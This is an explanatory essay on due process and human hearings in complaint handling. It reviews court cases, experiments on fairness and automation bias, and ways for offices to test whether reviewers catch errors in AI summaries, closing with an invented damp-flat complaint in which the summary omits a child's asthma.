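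Chatbots have weakened one of the court's reasons, since someone who struggles to write can now produce a clear statement in minutes. They haven't weakened its point about adapting an argument, and they may make written statements even less reliable for judging honesty. The court required only informal procedures, not a trial, and the city didn't have to provide a lawyer.

Justice Black dissented, objecting that governments would have to keep paying ineligible people until they had a hearing. The majority accepted that hearings would cost more, but thought the risk to people with nothing else to live on was worse.

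### Mathews v. Eldridge

Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the US Supreme Court took a different view of disability benefits. Eldridge had filled in a questionnaire, and a state agency had obtained reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant. He disputed the agency's provisional view by letter, but it concluded that he was no longer disabled. The court held that this process was enough before payments stopped, because he could have a full hearing afterwards and would receive back pay if he won.

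The judgment set out three things to weigh when deciding what procedure someone is due:

1. the private interest at stake;
2. the risk of a wrong decision under the current procedure, and how much another safeguard would probably reduce it;
3. the government's interest, including the cost of the safeguard.

The court decided Eldridge's case differently from Goldberg mainly because disability decisions usually depended on medical reports, and doctors can explain their findings well in writing. Honesty might matter in a few cases, but the court said procedures should fit "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions". It also thought disabled workers were less likely than welfare recipients to be destitute while they waited, though the wait for a final decision exceeded a year.

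In dissent, Justice Brennan called that assumption speculative. He pointed to indications that, after the payments stopped, Eldridge, his wife and their children lost their home to foreclosure, had their furniture repossessed and had to sleep in one bed. His account illustrates how a rule designed for typical cases can do great harm in an unusual one.

*Adaptable Due Process* argues that courts may have to weigh the three factors again because of automated decisions to end benefits, together with cuts to legal aid and stricter work requirements.

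### Weighing a £30 hearing

An invented example illustrates the Mathews balance. A complaints office decides 10,000 complaints a year on paper and wrongly dismisses 600 of them (6%). Giving every complainant a phone hearing would cost £30 each and cut wrong dismissals to 400 (4%). The hearings would cost £300,000 a year and prevent 200 wrong dismissals, or £1,500 for each one prevented.

Having a person hear complaints is a poor use of money if a wrong dismissal typically costs someone a £40 late fee, but well worth the cost if it typically leaves a disabled person without a £20,000 bathroom adaptation. Most offices handle both kinds of complaint, so the average loss across all complaints is a poor guide to which ones a person should hear.

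Suppose 2,000 of the complaints depend on disputed conversations, and hearings for these would prevent 150 of the 200 wrong dismissals. Hearing only these complainants would cost £60,000, or £400 for each wrong dismissal avoided. Extending hearings to the other 8,000 would cost £240,000 and prevent 50 more, at £4,800 each. An office that can reliably identify the disputed cases should start with them. But if an AI summary leaves out the disputed conversation, the office will put that case in the wrong group.

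In *The Supreme Court's Due Process Calculus for Administrative Adjudication*, the legal scholar Jerry Mashaw objected that the court had concentrated on technique and neglected the values behind due process, including dignity. In the example, at least 9,800 of the 10,000 hearings prevent no wrong dismissal, so they count only as a cost in the calculation. Yet for some of those complainants, the hearing may have been their only chance to explain themselves to the organisation that had harmed them.

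A defender of the balance could put a monetary value on being heard, but that treats a hearing like a service people might buy. If preventing a wrong dismissal is worth £500, the 200 avoided errors are worth £100,000, and the hearings break even if complainants value being heard at £20 each on average. Anyone who thinks a bereaved parent is owed a hearing won't change their mind because other complainants would rather have the £20.

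Hearings still cost money, however, despite Mashaw's objection. As the court pointed out in Mathews, spending on procedure can leave less money for people who deserve help. In a complaints office, £300,000 spent on hearings might otherwise pay for staff to clear a backlog. Dignity is a good reason to give some people a hearing even when the cost outweighs the expected benefit, but it can't justify one for everybody regardless of what the complaint is about.

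### Osborn v The Parole Board

British judges have given dignity a more explicit place in the law. The UK Supreme Court's *Osborn v The Parole Board* (2013) concerned three prisoners whom the board had refused an oral hearing. One of them, Michael Osborn, left prison on licence in February 2009 and was back in custody the same day after reaching his hostel 20 minutes late. He disputed several of the facts and said the hostel manager had agreed to a later time. In 2009–10, the board sent only 145 of 12,388 recall cases, or about 1%, to an oral hearing.

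The five judges unanimously ruled that the board had treated all three men unfairly. The board should hold an oral hearing when important facts are in dispute, when it can't fairly judge on paper whether someone's explanation is credible, or when a prisoner has reasonable grounds for saying he needs to meet the board to put his case effectively. If in doubt, it should hold the hearing.

Lord Reed, who gave the judgment, accepted that hearings can improve decisions. He quoted a psychiatrist on the board who said that hearing from a prisoner could sometimes reverse a preliminary view. He also held that people have a legitimate interest in taking part in decisions that affect them, if they have something relevant to say. He cited the philosopher Jeremy Waldron, who argued that applying a rule to a person, unlike deciding what to do about a dilapidated house, means respecting them as someone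 "capable of explaining themselves".

The judgment also repeats an eighteenth-century judge's remark that God let Adam make his defence before passing sentence. An all-knowing God did not need Adam's evidence, so the hearing must have had some other purpose. The example is useful for AI because it separates the two arguments completely. Even if a system never made a mistake, the person might still be owed a hearing.

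Lord Reed also ruled out making a hearing depend on the prisoner's chances of success, because the hearing itself might show that he has a good case. In response, the Parole Board's *Practice Guidance for Referring Cases to Oral Hearings* (2013) told staff that a hearing no longer had to be able to affect the outcome. The same reasoning counts against software that scores complaints for merit and offers a conversation only to people with high scores. Someone with learning difficulties could get a low score because their letter is confused, when the difficulty they have in writing is why they need to talk to someone.

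All three court cases concern people who stood to lose an income or their liberty, and few complaints involve such high stakes. The judges also assumed that a human would conduct the hearing, so they did not decide whether an AI could.

### Experiments on fairness and empathy

*Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021) reviews earlier experiments comparing human and automated decisions. People thought algorithms were fairer in some studies but preferred humans in others, particularly for tasks that seemed to need human skills.

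In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) asked Americans to rate the fairness of invented cases about consumer arbitration, bail and sentencing. They varied whether the judge was human or AI, whether there was a hearing, and whether people could understand the decision. Participants rated human judges as fairer than AI judges, but a hearing raised the ratings of both. An AI judge that held a hearing could seem about as fair as a human judge who didn't.

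An exploratory analysis suggested that the gap came more from beliefs about accuracy and thoroughness than from doubts about whether the AI understood the person or let them speak. This counts somewhat against the dignity argument as an account of what most people care about. But the participants were judging other people's cases, and someone reading a bail scenario may feel differently about a complaint over their own mother's death.

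Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) ran a larger follow-up with 7,651 participants, *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, in which a human saw an algorithm's recommendation but had the final say. Adding the human closed the fairness gap even when that person barely examined the case, although it only partly closed the gap among Black liberal participants. The researchers warn of "human-washing", in which token oversight makes a flawed automated process look legitimate. A complaint body therefore can't use satisfaction scores to show that its staff listened.

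Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, asked 1,919 American job seekers to imagine being judged themselves and to choose between pairs of hiring systems. Job seekers were about 27 percentage points more likely to choose a system if a human made the final decision, about 28.5 points more likely if it wrongly rejected 10% of qualified applicants rather than 30%, and about 16 points more likely if rejected applicants had a right to human review.

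The value applicants placed on the right of review hardly changed when the system made more mistakes. It should have risen if they wanted review only to correct mistakes. This fits the view that people care about procedure partly for its own sake, but the researchers acknowledge another possible explanation, that people may doubt whether an appeal would work in an organisation that makes so many errors. The choices were hypothetical, and every safeguard was free and instant, whereas a person with a real complaint might have to choose between an immediate response from an AI and a long wait for a human.

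People also receive sympathy differently when they believe a human is listening. In nine studies with more than 6,000 participants, Rubin and colleagues (2025) showed people AI-written responses to their emotional experiences. People found responses labelled as human more empathic and supportive than those labelled as AI. They also felt less supported when they suspected that the "human" had used AI. An office that exploited this by putting a caseworker's name on an AI's condolences would be deceiving the complainant, who would probably feel much worse on finding out.

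People sometimes prefer not to have a human listener. Lucas and colleagues (2014) had people talk about themselves to an animated on-screen interviewer. Those who believed it was fully automated reported less fear of revealing things and showed more sadness than those who believed a person was controlling it. By contrast, Ho, Hancock and Miner (2018) found that people benefited about equally from confiding in what they thought was a chatbot or a person. Neither experiment involved complaints, where the person usually wants the organisation to act on what they say. A machine may still be a good place to start a painful account, provided it makes clear beforehand who will read the conversation.

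### Huq's case against a general right

In 2020, the law professor Aziz Huq considered four possible grounds for a general right to a human decision when governments use predictive software: accuracy, people's interest in taking part and receiving reasons, the need for reasoned and individual treatment, and harmful effects on others. He concluded that none of them justifies such a right. Humans also make mistakes, show prejudice and give reasons that hide their real motives. Huq proposed that people should usually have a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which they could enforce in court.

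This is a convincing objection to requiring a human for every complaint. A tested system may treat a thousand parking complaints more consistently than twenty bored officials would. But Huq was writing about software that predicts outcomes, not about who should listen to someone's account of an injury. A right to a hearing is also narrower than a right to a human decision. For example, a person could hear a tenant describe her flat while software calculated the compensation.

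Calibration can show that a tool is wrong in 4% of cases, but not whether a particular complainant's case is one of them, which is what she wants to know. Even so, Huq is right that anyone who wants a human hearing for a type of complaint should be able to explain what the human would add.

### Four complaints

In a harassment complaint, a warehouse worker says that her supervisor touched her in a stockroom with no cameras, and he denies it. Much depends on what each of them says, so a person should interview both, ask about details that messages or shift records can confirm, and avoid relying on who looks nervous. She should be able to give her first account to a chatbot if she prefers, and the investigator should then read her exact words before meeting her. If the employer calls a grievance hearing, she can normally bring a companion. The supervisor could lose his job, so he has as strong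 a claim to a hearing as she does.

A customer's gas bill gives a meter reading of 8,412, but his photograph of the meter shows 4,812. Nobody's honesty is in question and a phone call would add nothing to the photograph, so software can correct the bill and apologise. *AI, Small Voices and Access to Justice*, from Britain's Furniture and Home Improvement Ombudsman, says AI should never replace "meaningful human engagement with complainants". Taken literally, that would require a person here too, which would waste the customer's time and the supplier's. The customer should be able to reach a person if the correction fails, and a threat of disconnection would be a reason to involve one immediately.

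A prisoner says that an officer falsely recorded him as aggressive after an argument about a missed visit. The entry could affect his privileges and later count against him at a parole hearing. Osborn's reasoning fits this complaint well, though it doesn't govern every prison complaint. The facts are in dispute, the consequences may be serious, and he may find writing hard, so he needs to speak to someone who doesn't work with the officer. If he were complaining only about a lost radio, the property list would probably be enough.

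American law has long made a similar distinction based on what a prisoner stands to lose. In *Constituting Security and Fairness*, Resnik describes how Nebraska prisoners won a 1974 ruling that prisons must let them be heard and present evidence before revoking sentence reductions they had earned.

**A bereaved family's complaint.** The widower who wrote "I don't want money, I want someone to tell me why" has read his wife's hospital notes and found a four-hour gap on the night she died. The records may already establish that nobody checked on her, in which case a meeting with him would prevent no error on the Mathews balance. He still has the strongest claim of the four to a human listener, because he is asking for an explanation from someone who was responsible for her care. The hospital should offer him a meeting with a senior doctor or nurse who can explain the gap and apologise for it,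 or a written answer if he can't face returning. AI could help staff organise the records beforehand. Whoever meets him should first read his letter in full, so that he doesn't have to begin by telling them how she died.

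## Whether human review catches the AI's errors

Many complainants will rely on someone they don't know to check what the AI wrote before the office acts on it. Most promises that people remain in charge depend on that check.

The person who approves the AI's output may be reviewing it or only signing off on whatever the software produced. To review it, they need the power to change the outcome and enough knowledge of the case to tell when to do so. Job titles don't show whether someone has both. Suppose a case handler receives 80 suggested closures at nine o'clock and must clear them by noon. She may reject any of them, but she has just over two minutes for each. If keeping a complaint open also means finding the letter in another system and writing a justification, she will approve most of the closures.

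Signing can also change how people see their own part in the result. In a drone-oversight experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), people who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to the crash than people who did. The case handler may feel similarly about the closures, even though her name is on the letters.

### Tools labelled as decision support

In a report of 31 March 2026, the ICO found that employers wrongly described hiring tools as decision support. The regulator had engaged with over 30 employers, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations*. Employers generally told it that hiring managers looked at candidates' scores on a dashboard and then selected people by hand, and the employers thought this was enough human involvement.

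The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a chapter of that report, describes a tool that marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager was trained to review every score, but concentrates on the green candidates, looks at some of the amber ones and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated, even though the manager makes the final click.

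The same manager can therefore review one candidate and simply sign off on the next. Candidates the tool scores low get the least attention, though they lose the most if a score is wrong. A complaints office would have the same problem if its staff read only the complaints that software rated "high merit" and cleared the rest in a batch.

Volume is a large part of the cause. The ICO's *Key findings* cites a company with about 10,000 applications for 100 jobs, and notes that the tension between speed and human involvement was most noticeable when employers rejected people. Many employers hadn't put the legal safeguards for automated decisions in place because they didn't believe their tools were making decisions. The ICO expects them either to involve a person properly in every decision or to accept that the tool decides and apply the safeguards. The second option can be better for a complainant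 than a token human check, because someone who knows that software rejected their complaint also knows to ask for a person.

The ICO examined employers' processes and didn't follow what happened to candidates, so its report can't show how many people the tools wrongly rejected.

### Automation bias and anchoring

Even a reviewer with time and authority may defer to the software. Automation bias is the tendency to give a machine's output too much weight and to discount evidence against it. It can lead a reviewer to follow wrong advice, or to miss a problem because the software didn't flag it.

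Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. Suppose software suggests £150 for a complaint that a case handler would have valued at £600. She thinks £150 is far too low and awards £250. Although she has overruled the software, the complainant gets £350 less than if she had never seen its figure.

Both effects are likely to be worse when the reviewer sees only the AI's summary. She needs information that contradicts the output to resist automation bias, and a summary that leaves out the nurses in the hospital taxi complaint contains none. Resisting anchoring requires another starting point, but she has already learned what the complaint is about from the summary. She can check the summary's grammar and logic, but it will probably pass both checks despite the omission.

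### Green's argument against oversight rules

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) surveyed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world and concluded that people mostly can't provide the oversight these rules require. Green argued that the rules may do more harm than good because they make faulty tools look safe to adopt.

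Some policies restrict only decisions made by software alone, so an agency can avoid the restrictions by adding a token human reviewer. Others rely on staff to use their discretion. Green cites London police officers who judged facial recognition matches to be correct at three times the true rate. When American judges overrode risk-scoring tools, they often did so to detain people whom the tools had recommended releasing. Seven of the 41 policy documents call for "meaningful" human involvement, which usually includes understanding how the tool works. Yet in several experiments, explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more.

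In Green's view, the harm comes from the reassurance that human review offers. An agency can adopt a tool it couldn't otherwise justify because a person will supposedly catch the tool's mistakes. When a mistake gets through, a frontline worker with little power takes the blame, while the managers and vendors who designed the system avoid it.

One reply to Green is that oversight fails when offices set it up badly. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) argues that oversight is effective if and only if the person has the power to affect the outcome, enough understanding of the situation, control over their own actions, and intentions that fit the role. These conditions help diagnose a failure, but the claim is nearly true by definition. It also doesn't show that a busy agency can meet the conditions, which is what Green doubts.

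Evidence from people doing their own jobs is a better counterargument. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as guessing whether a criminal would reoffend. When experts did realistic work, the evidence of bias was much weaker or absent. Green also acknowledges that child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their tool's errors.

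Green was mainly concerned with predictions, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, which a reviewer cannot look up. An AI summary of a complaint is easier to check than a risk score because a reviewer who has the original letter can confirm details in it, such as whether a man told two nurses about his stairs. Checking the summary is no quicker, however, if the letter is long.

These replies weaken the claim that people can't oversee software, but not the point about false reassurance, because an office that has never measured how well its reviewers catch errors has no grounds for promising that they do. Green proposes requiring agencies to publish evidence that their form of oversight works, and to win public approval, before using a tool.

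### Caseworkers and a chatbot with planted errors

In the experiment closest to complaint handling, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026, *LLMs in social services*) gave 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles charities 45 multiple-choice questions about food benefits. These caseworkers help people apply but don't decide claims. Thirty-one worked alone, and the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers had chosen in advance which suggestions would be wrong.

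| Accuracy of the chatbot's suggestions | Average accuracy of the caseworkers |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 49% |
| 53–73% | 57.1% |
| 80–93% | 73.2% |
| 96–100% | 76.3% |

Even a poor chatbot helped on average, but a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by two-thirds on the easiest questions, which people working alone usually got right. Many caseworkers evidently gave up an answer they would have reached by themselves.

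Caseworkers also ignored good advice. On the hardest questions, those whose chatbot was always right scored only 65%, when copying its answers would have given them 100%. They had trouble telling good suggestions from bad ones, so being more suspicious wouldn't have solved the problem.

The researchers asked the caseworkers not to look anything up, which put them in much the same position as a reviewer who has only the AI's summary. They might have caught more errors with the rulebook open. Over a third failed an attention check, but the results were similar for those who passed, and people clearing a long queue are often inattentive too.

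### Doctors who could see the sources

Doctors in another experiment did have something to check, because the AI cited sources for its answers. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 doctors working in dermatology answered 16 questions each. For each question, they gave their own answer, then saw the AI's answer and its sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could change their minds.

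The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after they saw the AI's answers. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. This gain mostly shows that the AI helped the doctors. The 48 decisions in which the doctor was right at first and the AI was wrong show how often the doctors caught the AI's errors. They kept their own answer in 31 of them, or 65%.

This figure varied widely with the sources. Doctors kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the sources supported the AI's wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when at least one seemed to. These numbers are small, and the misleading sources may have come with harder questions. Still, the results should worry an office that puts a genuine quotation beside each claim in a summary, because the quotation can make a wrong claim more convincing even though it makes checking easier.

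A person working with an AI doesn't reliably do better than the AI alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, but not automatically better than the AI by itself.

### Benefits adjudicators and child welfare notes

*Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in Colorado in which staff liked an AI tool, but it made no measurable difference. The researchers built the tool to draft follow-up questions for officials who decide unemployment claims. The officials could edit, delete or add to the drafts. A quality team compared these officials' questions on real past cases with those of colleagues who had no AI.

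The officials rated the system highly, and its questions were much better than those in the historical files. But they were no better than the questions colleagues wrote unaided in the same trial, and they took as long to produce. Perhaps everyone in the trial took more care than usual. If the researchers had compared the AI only with old files, or only asked the users, they would have concluded that it improved the work. The AI may still have made officials more consistent with one another.

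A reviewer also has to understand the record. In *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026) worked with a Canadian child welfare agency to test whether a small model, Llama 3.1, could identify case notes that showed work on a family's agreed goals. One researcher labelled 6,031 notes from 100 cases by hand for comparison. The study shows why social workers could find it difficult to notice the model's mistakes, though it didn't test whether they would.

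The model did worst on long cases. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.60 for cases that closed within about five months and 0.40 for those that took roughly eight to thirteen months. A busy reviewer is also least likely to read long files in full. Some mistakes were hard to spot without inside knowledge. The model could miss that a hospital's initials and a "Form 1" indicated mental health care, and so could a reviewer from outside the agency.

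Some notes had no obvious right answer. One family's goal was to work with a mediator, but their caseworker had reluctantly ended up mediating between the parents herself. The researcher had to ask colleagues at the agency whether this counted as progress, and they saw a case for either answer. Complaint labels can be just as debatable, so a reviewer's label can differ from the software's without either being wrong.

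### What reviewers need

Reviewers need the authority to change the outcome, because without it they can notice an error and still have to let it through. But that authority doesn't make them good at noticing errors, as Green's example of the American judges shows.

Reviewers also need time. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts used AI help to estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, they dropped a correct judgement for the AI's wrong one. The 560 include assessments in which the AI was right, so the 7% understates how often the experts gave in to bad advice. Time pressure did not change the 7% rate but made the errors more severe. More time alone may not stop reviewers from deferring, but nobody can compare a summary with a fifty-page record in two minutes, so the other conditions don't help unless reviewers have enough time.

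Reviewers should have the source record open beside the AI's output. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), summarising earlier research, reports that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easier than doing the task unaided. Links from a summary to the record make its claims easy to check, but they don't make omissions easy to spot. Access to the record also doesn't guarantee a real check. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), 87% of participants used at least one fact-checking tool, yet some still relied too much on a chatbot, and some checked its answers by asking the same chatbot again. A log of opened documents therefore doesn't prove that anyone read them critically.

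*Trusting the Tool* summarises research showing that asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer also reduces over-reliance. It works against anchoring in particular, because the reviewer forms their own view first. It doesn't fully prevent over-reliance, since Chanda and colleagues' doctors all answered first and still gave up correct answers. A case handler could read the letter and write one line on what the complainant alleges and wants before opening the summary. This takes up most of the time the summary was meant to save, so an office might require it only where a mistake would be serious, such as before closing a complaint.

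Finally, reviewers shouldn't face extra work or penalties for disagreeing with the AI. None of these experiments punished people for disagreeing, so the evidence is indirect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions and were less likely to correct wrong ones when a correction took extra effort. Many offices unintentionally add this effort by requiring written reasons only when staff override the software. Requiring a sentence of explanation either way would remove the difference. Targets for cases closed per hour also penalize reviewers who stop to investigate, because they fall behind.

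### Why the override rate proves nothing by itself

Offices often track the override rate, the share of the AI's outputs that staff reject, but this rate alone doesn't show how many errors staff miss. The rate would be 2% if the software were wrong in 2% of cases and staff caught every error. It would also be 2% if the software were wrong in 20% of cases and staff caught a tenth of the errors.

Reviewers should rarely override very accurate software. In a trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, so perfect reviewers would have overridden it 2.3% of the time.

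A high override rate isn't reassuring either, because reviewers may be rejecting good output. Green notes that some official guidance treats frequent agreement with software as a sign that the software is really deciding alone. Frequent agreement is a reasonable ground for suspicion, but an office that set a target for disagreement could meet it by having staff overrule the software at random.

### Planting fifty errors

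An office can measure how many errors its reviewers catch only if it knows where the errors are. It can take closed complaints with accurate summaries, put a known error into 50 of the summaries, and mix the altered summaries with unaltered ones in the reviewers' ordinary work. Staff should know that tests take place but not which cases are tests. Because the complaints are already closed, a missed error can't harm anyone.

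If reviewers catch 30 of the 50 planted errors, the detection rate is 60%, but the true rate could be much higher or lower because the sample is small. The standard error is the square root of 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 50, or about 0.069, and 1.96 standard errors either side of 60% gives a 95% interval of roughly 46% to 74%. If reviewers caught 120 of 200 planted errors, the interval would be 53% to 67%. Either interval would be wider than this formula gives if only a few reviewers did all the checking, since one careless person could miss many errors.

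The interval also matters when an office tries to improve how many errors its reviewers catch. If they catch 35 of the next 50 errors after a training course, the rise from 60% to 70% could easily be luck.

The unaltered summaries are needed to count false alarms, because a reviewer who flags everything will catch all 50 errors. If reviewers flag 60% of the faulty summaries and 50% of the good ones, they are doing little better than guessing.

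The office should also break the result down by type of error. Suppose it planted 25 invented facts and 25 omissions, and reviewers caught 23 of the inventions and 7 of the omissions. The total is still 30, but the reviewers missed nearly three-quarters of the omissions, probably because they aren't reading the source record. More training in spotting odd statements won't help them catch omissions.

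A test with planted errors is likely to overstate how well reviewers catch real ones. Planted errors may be cruder than real ones, and people are better at finding things that appear often. In a 2005 study by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images for a target object missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. An office should therefore plant errors in only a small share of cases, even though the test will take longer.

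The office can estimate how many errors get past reviewers by combining the detection rate with the software's error rate. At the Home Office trial's rate of about 90 faulty summaries per 1,000, reviewers who catch 60% would miss 36, with a 95% interval of about 23 to 49. Whether that is acceptable depends on the complaints. If the missed errors concern late parcels, the office might reasonably carry on and correct mistakes when customers object. If they concern home care or abuse, it should have someone read the original complaint, whatever the summary contains.

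## Records and notices that make decisions visible

A case handler working through a queue may not realize that she is deciding how long a family will wait. Offices try to prevent this with records and notices.

Records and notices have three audiences. Before confirming anything, the case handler needs to know what the confirmation will settle and which facts it depends on. The complainant needs to know what the office decided and why, while there is still time to object. An auditor or a court may not review the case for years, and will then need a complete, unaltered record.

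Auditors are the easiest audience to satisfy, because software can log everything without any effort from staff. An auditor could reconstruct the whole case from a log, which might hold the complainant's letter, the instructions to the model, the summary it produced and the exact time somebody pressed "confirm". But case handlers don't consult the log while working through their queues, and complainants probably don't know it exists.

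Courts need evidence of how decision-makers used AI. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* describes a Canadian decision that set aside an award because the arbitrator relied too much on AI, and raises the question of how anyone could detect such reliance in an award without obvious mistakes. A log might show that the arbitrator changed nothing in the AI's draft and never opened the exhibits.

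### What complaint bodies log and disclose

Under its AI policy, the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman must log all prompts, queries, inputs and outputs "for monitoring and audit purposes". Complainants have a right to know when the office used AI, what the AI did and how much human oversight there was, and the office promises an explanation to anyone who asks. Trained staff must check AI outputs used in an investigation before including them in formal casework. The policy's example of an incident to report is an inaccurate AI summary that would affect a complainant if a caseworker relied on it unchecked.

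The policy therefore has something for all three audiences, but its logging rule doesn't cover enough for the office to keep its promise about oversight. Prompts and outputs show what the AI did. To tell a complainant how much oversight there was, the office also needs a record of what the person did, such as whether she opened the letter and how long she spent on it. Without that record, the office can only describe the oversight its policy requires, which may be very different from what happened.

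Other bodies have described records that are less useful to a complainant. EWOSA, the South Australian energy and water ombudsman, keeps an internal register of its AI tools that lists each tool's purpose, owner, safeguards and approval status. The register helps managers keep track of the tools but doesn't show which ones affected a particular complaint.

The Ombuds Group, which runs British dispute schemes for rail, retail, furniture and other sectors, has adopted a platform called Ctrl AI. Lagonsin (2026), in *Ombuds Group adopts Ctrl AI for dispute resolution*, reports the companies' claims that the platform is fully auditable and that a named handler signs off every output. If the scheme passes on the handler's name, the complainant has someone to ask about the decision, but the sign-off doesn't show that the handler understood what they were deciding.

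The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, publishes a general notice about her office's use of AI. Staff may use it to summarise large documents, research the law and improve drafts, but not to assess admissibility, prioritise complaints or determine outcomes. Because the office rules out those uses, it has fewer decision points to disclose. But people cannot tell from a general notice whether staff used AI to summarise their documents.

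The European Ombudsman's *Closing Note on the Strategic Initiative on how the European Commission decides* concerned, among other things, a planned tool to help the Commission research and draft replies to thousands of complaints a year about breaches of EU law. It suggested that the Commission might need to tell people when AI had helped prepare a reply, and whether it had helped with research or drafting. It also noted that reviewers can't repeat all of an AI's reasoning without losing the time it saved. Complainants already know their own case, so this is a good reason to give them something to check.

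Ombudsman bodies have also begun to agree on common principles. The International Ombudsman Institute, whose members include more than 200 public-sector offices, adopted an ethics guide in May 2026. According to Ombuds Blog (2026), the guide emphasises that technology should support human judgment, not replace it. An office could follow that principle without telling complainants what the technology did.

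In October, the European Network of Ombudsmen included a code on the use of technology in its 30th anniversary report (The Brussels Times, *Europe’s ombudsmen mark 30 years with focus on tech, climate, rights*, 2026). The code, available separately as the European Ombudsman's *The Code of Good Practice for Ombudsmen Institutions* (2026), also covers AI. Offices have had it for only a few weeks, so it is too early to judge its effect.

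### The experts who used AI

A recent European case shows what can go wrong when an office asks for records only after someone complains. The case concerns grant applications, but a rejected applicant is in a similar position to a complainant.

A Polish company was turned down for EU innovation funding and suspected that the outside experts who assessed its proposal had handed the work to AI. The European Ombudsman opened an inquiry in February 2026. According to her opening letter, *How the European Innovation Council and SMEs Executive Agency (EISMEA)*, when the agency in charge asked the experts, some admitted using AI, though only to edit their reviews and look up background information. The company also feared that the experts had exposed its business secrets by uploading parts of the proposal, and it wanted compensation.

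The European Ombudsman thought the agency had explained its assessment clearly, so she investigated the rules instead of pursuing those points. By the time she finished, the Commission had specified that experts may use outside AI tools only for ancillary tasks and must document what they do. She called this an improvement, but thought it "not optimal" for EU bodies to ask for the documentation only after a complaint. She suggested that the Commission explore how experts could hand it over proactively. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission to improve recording of AI use in evaluation* (2026), which announced the decision on 30 October, described the aim as stronger accountability and transparency.

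She was right to object to the timing, because applicants can't complain about AI use they don't suspect. If records stay with the expert until someone complains, they mostly help applicants who correctly guess that AI was used. If the agency knew about the AI use earlier, it could also question the expert before relying on the review.

However, her suggestion would make the experts' AI use visible to the Commission but not necessarily to applicants, who would still depend on the Commission to pass the information on. A complaints office has the same gap if its managers receive monthly figures on AI use but its complainants receive nothing.

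### Asking the parties to confirm the summary

At the American Arbitration Association (AAA), which runs private dispute resolution, an AI arbitrator summarises each side's claims and submissions, and the parties check that the summaries are accurate before the case is decided, according to the AAA's *AI Arbitrator*. Sinnott, writing for the law firm Gowling WLG, explains that the system drafts an award only after it has the submissions, the evidence and the parties' confirmations. A human arbitrator then reviews the case and makes the final decision.

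The American Arbitration Association and its international division (AAA-ICDR) describe the parties as "the first level of human oversight". The parties know what they meant to argue, and they check before the draft award, when a correction takes little work.

It covers only the first part of the process, because the AAA doesn't show the parties the AI's draft award. If the AI interprets a builder's argument correctly but gives it too little weight, only the arbitrator can catch the error before the award is issued.

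The cases are also much easier than many complaints. According to Akin Gump's *International Arbitration*, both sides must agree to use the tool, and it takes only low-value construction disputes decided on documents, with no live witnesses or complex issues. Dechert reported in April 2026 that the AAA planned to extend it to other kinds of dispute later that year. By contrast, someone complaining about a landlord hasn't chosen the landlord's software and may be reading the summary on a phone at work.

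A complaints office that copied this step should replace the question "Is this summary correct?" with "What have we left out or got wrong?", because the first invites a yes even if the most important fact is missing. It should also treat a confirmation as a chance to correct the record, never as a waiver. Otherwise it could answer a later objection by pointing out that the complainant had approved the summary, and the check would have left her worse off.

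### Damp in a rented flat

An invented complaint shows how an omission can pass through several stages of a process even when the office logs every step. A tenant of a housing association in England sends a 400-word email. Her bedroom wall has been damp since November, the wallpaper is peeling and repair staff have twice failed to turn up. Near the end she writes, "my daughter's asthma has been bad again, they share the room with me". She wants the wall repaired and an explanation for the missed visits.

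The AI's summary covers the wall, the wallpaper and the missed visits, but leaves out the asthma.

| Step | What the software did | Who saw its work | What the tenant heard | What could have caught the omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1: summary (decision point) | Cut 400 words to 50 | Nobody | "We have received your complaint" | Sending her the summary |
| Day 1: urgency (decision point) | Suggested "routine" | An officer, who approved 70 ratings in 20 minutes | Nothing | Reading the email, or a health trigger that searched the email |
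| Day 4: questions | Asked which room was damp and when staff had failed to come | Nobody | The two questions | Asking how the damp affected the household |
| Day 26: inspection (decision point) | Gave the surveyor the summary | The surveyor, who graded the mould as minor | The date of the visit | Asking who slept in the room |
| Day 30: remedy (decision point) | Drafted an offer of a mould wash within eight weeks and £75 | The case handler, who also read the survey | The offer | Reading the email first, or listing the facts behind the offer |
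| Day 58: closure (decision point) | Closed the complaint after 28 days without a reply | Nobody | "Your complaint is closed" | Asking her beforehand whether anything was outstanding |

The summary is a decision point because everyone who handled the complaint afterwards used it instead of the email. The questions on day 4 are not a decision point because they settled nothing, but they were a missed opportunity. The tenant didn't mention the asthma again when she answered them because she had already told the landlord about it.

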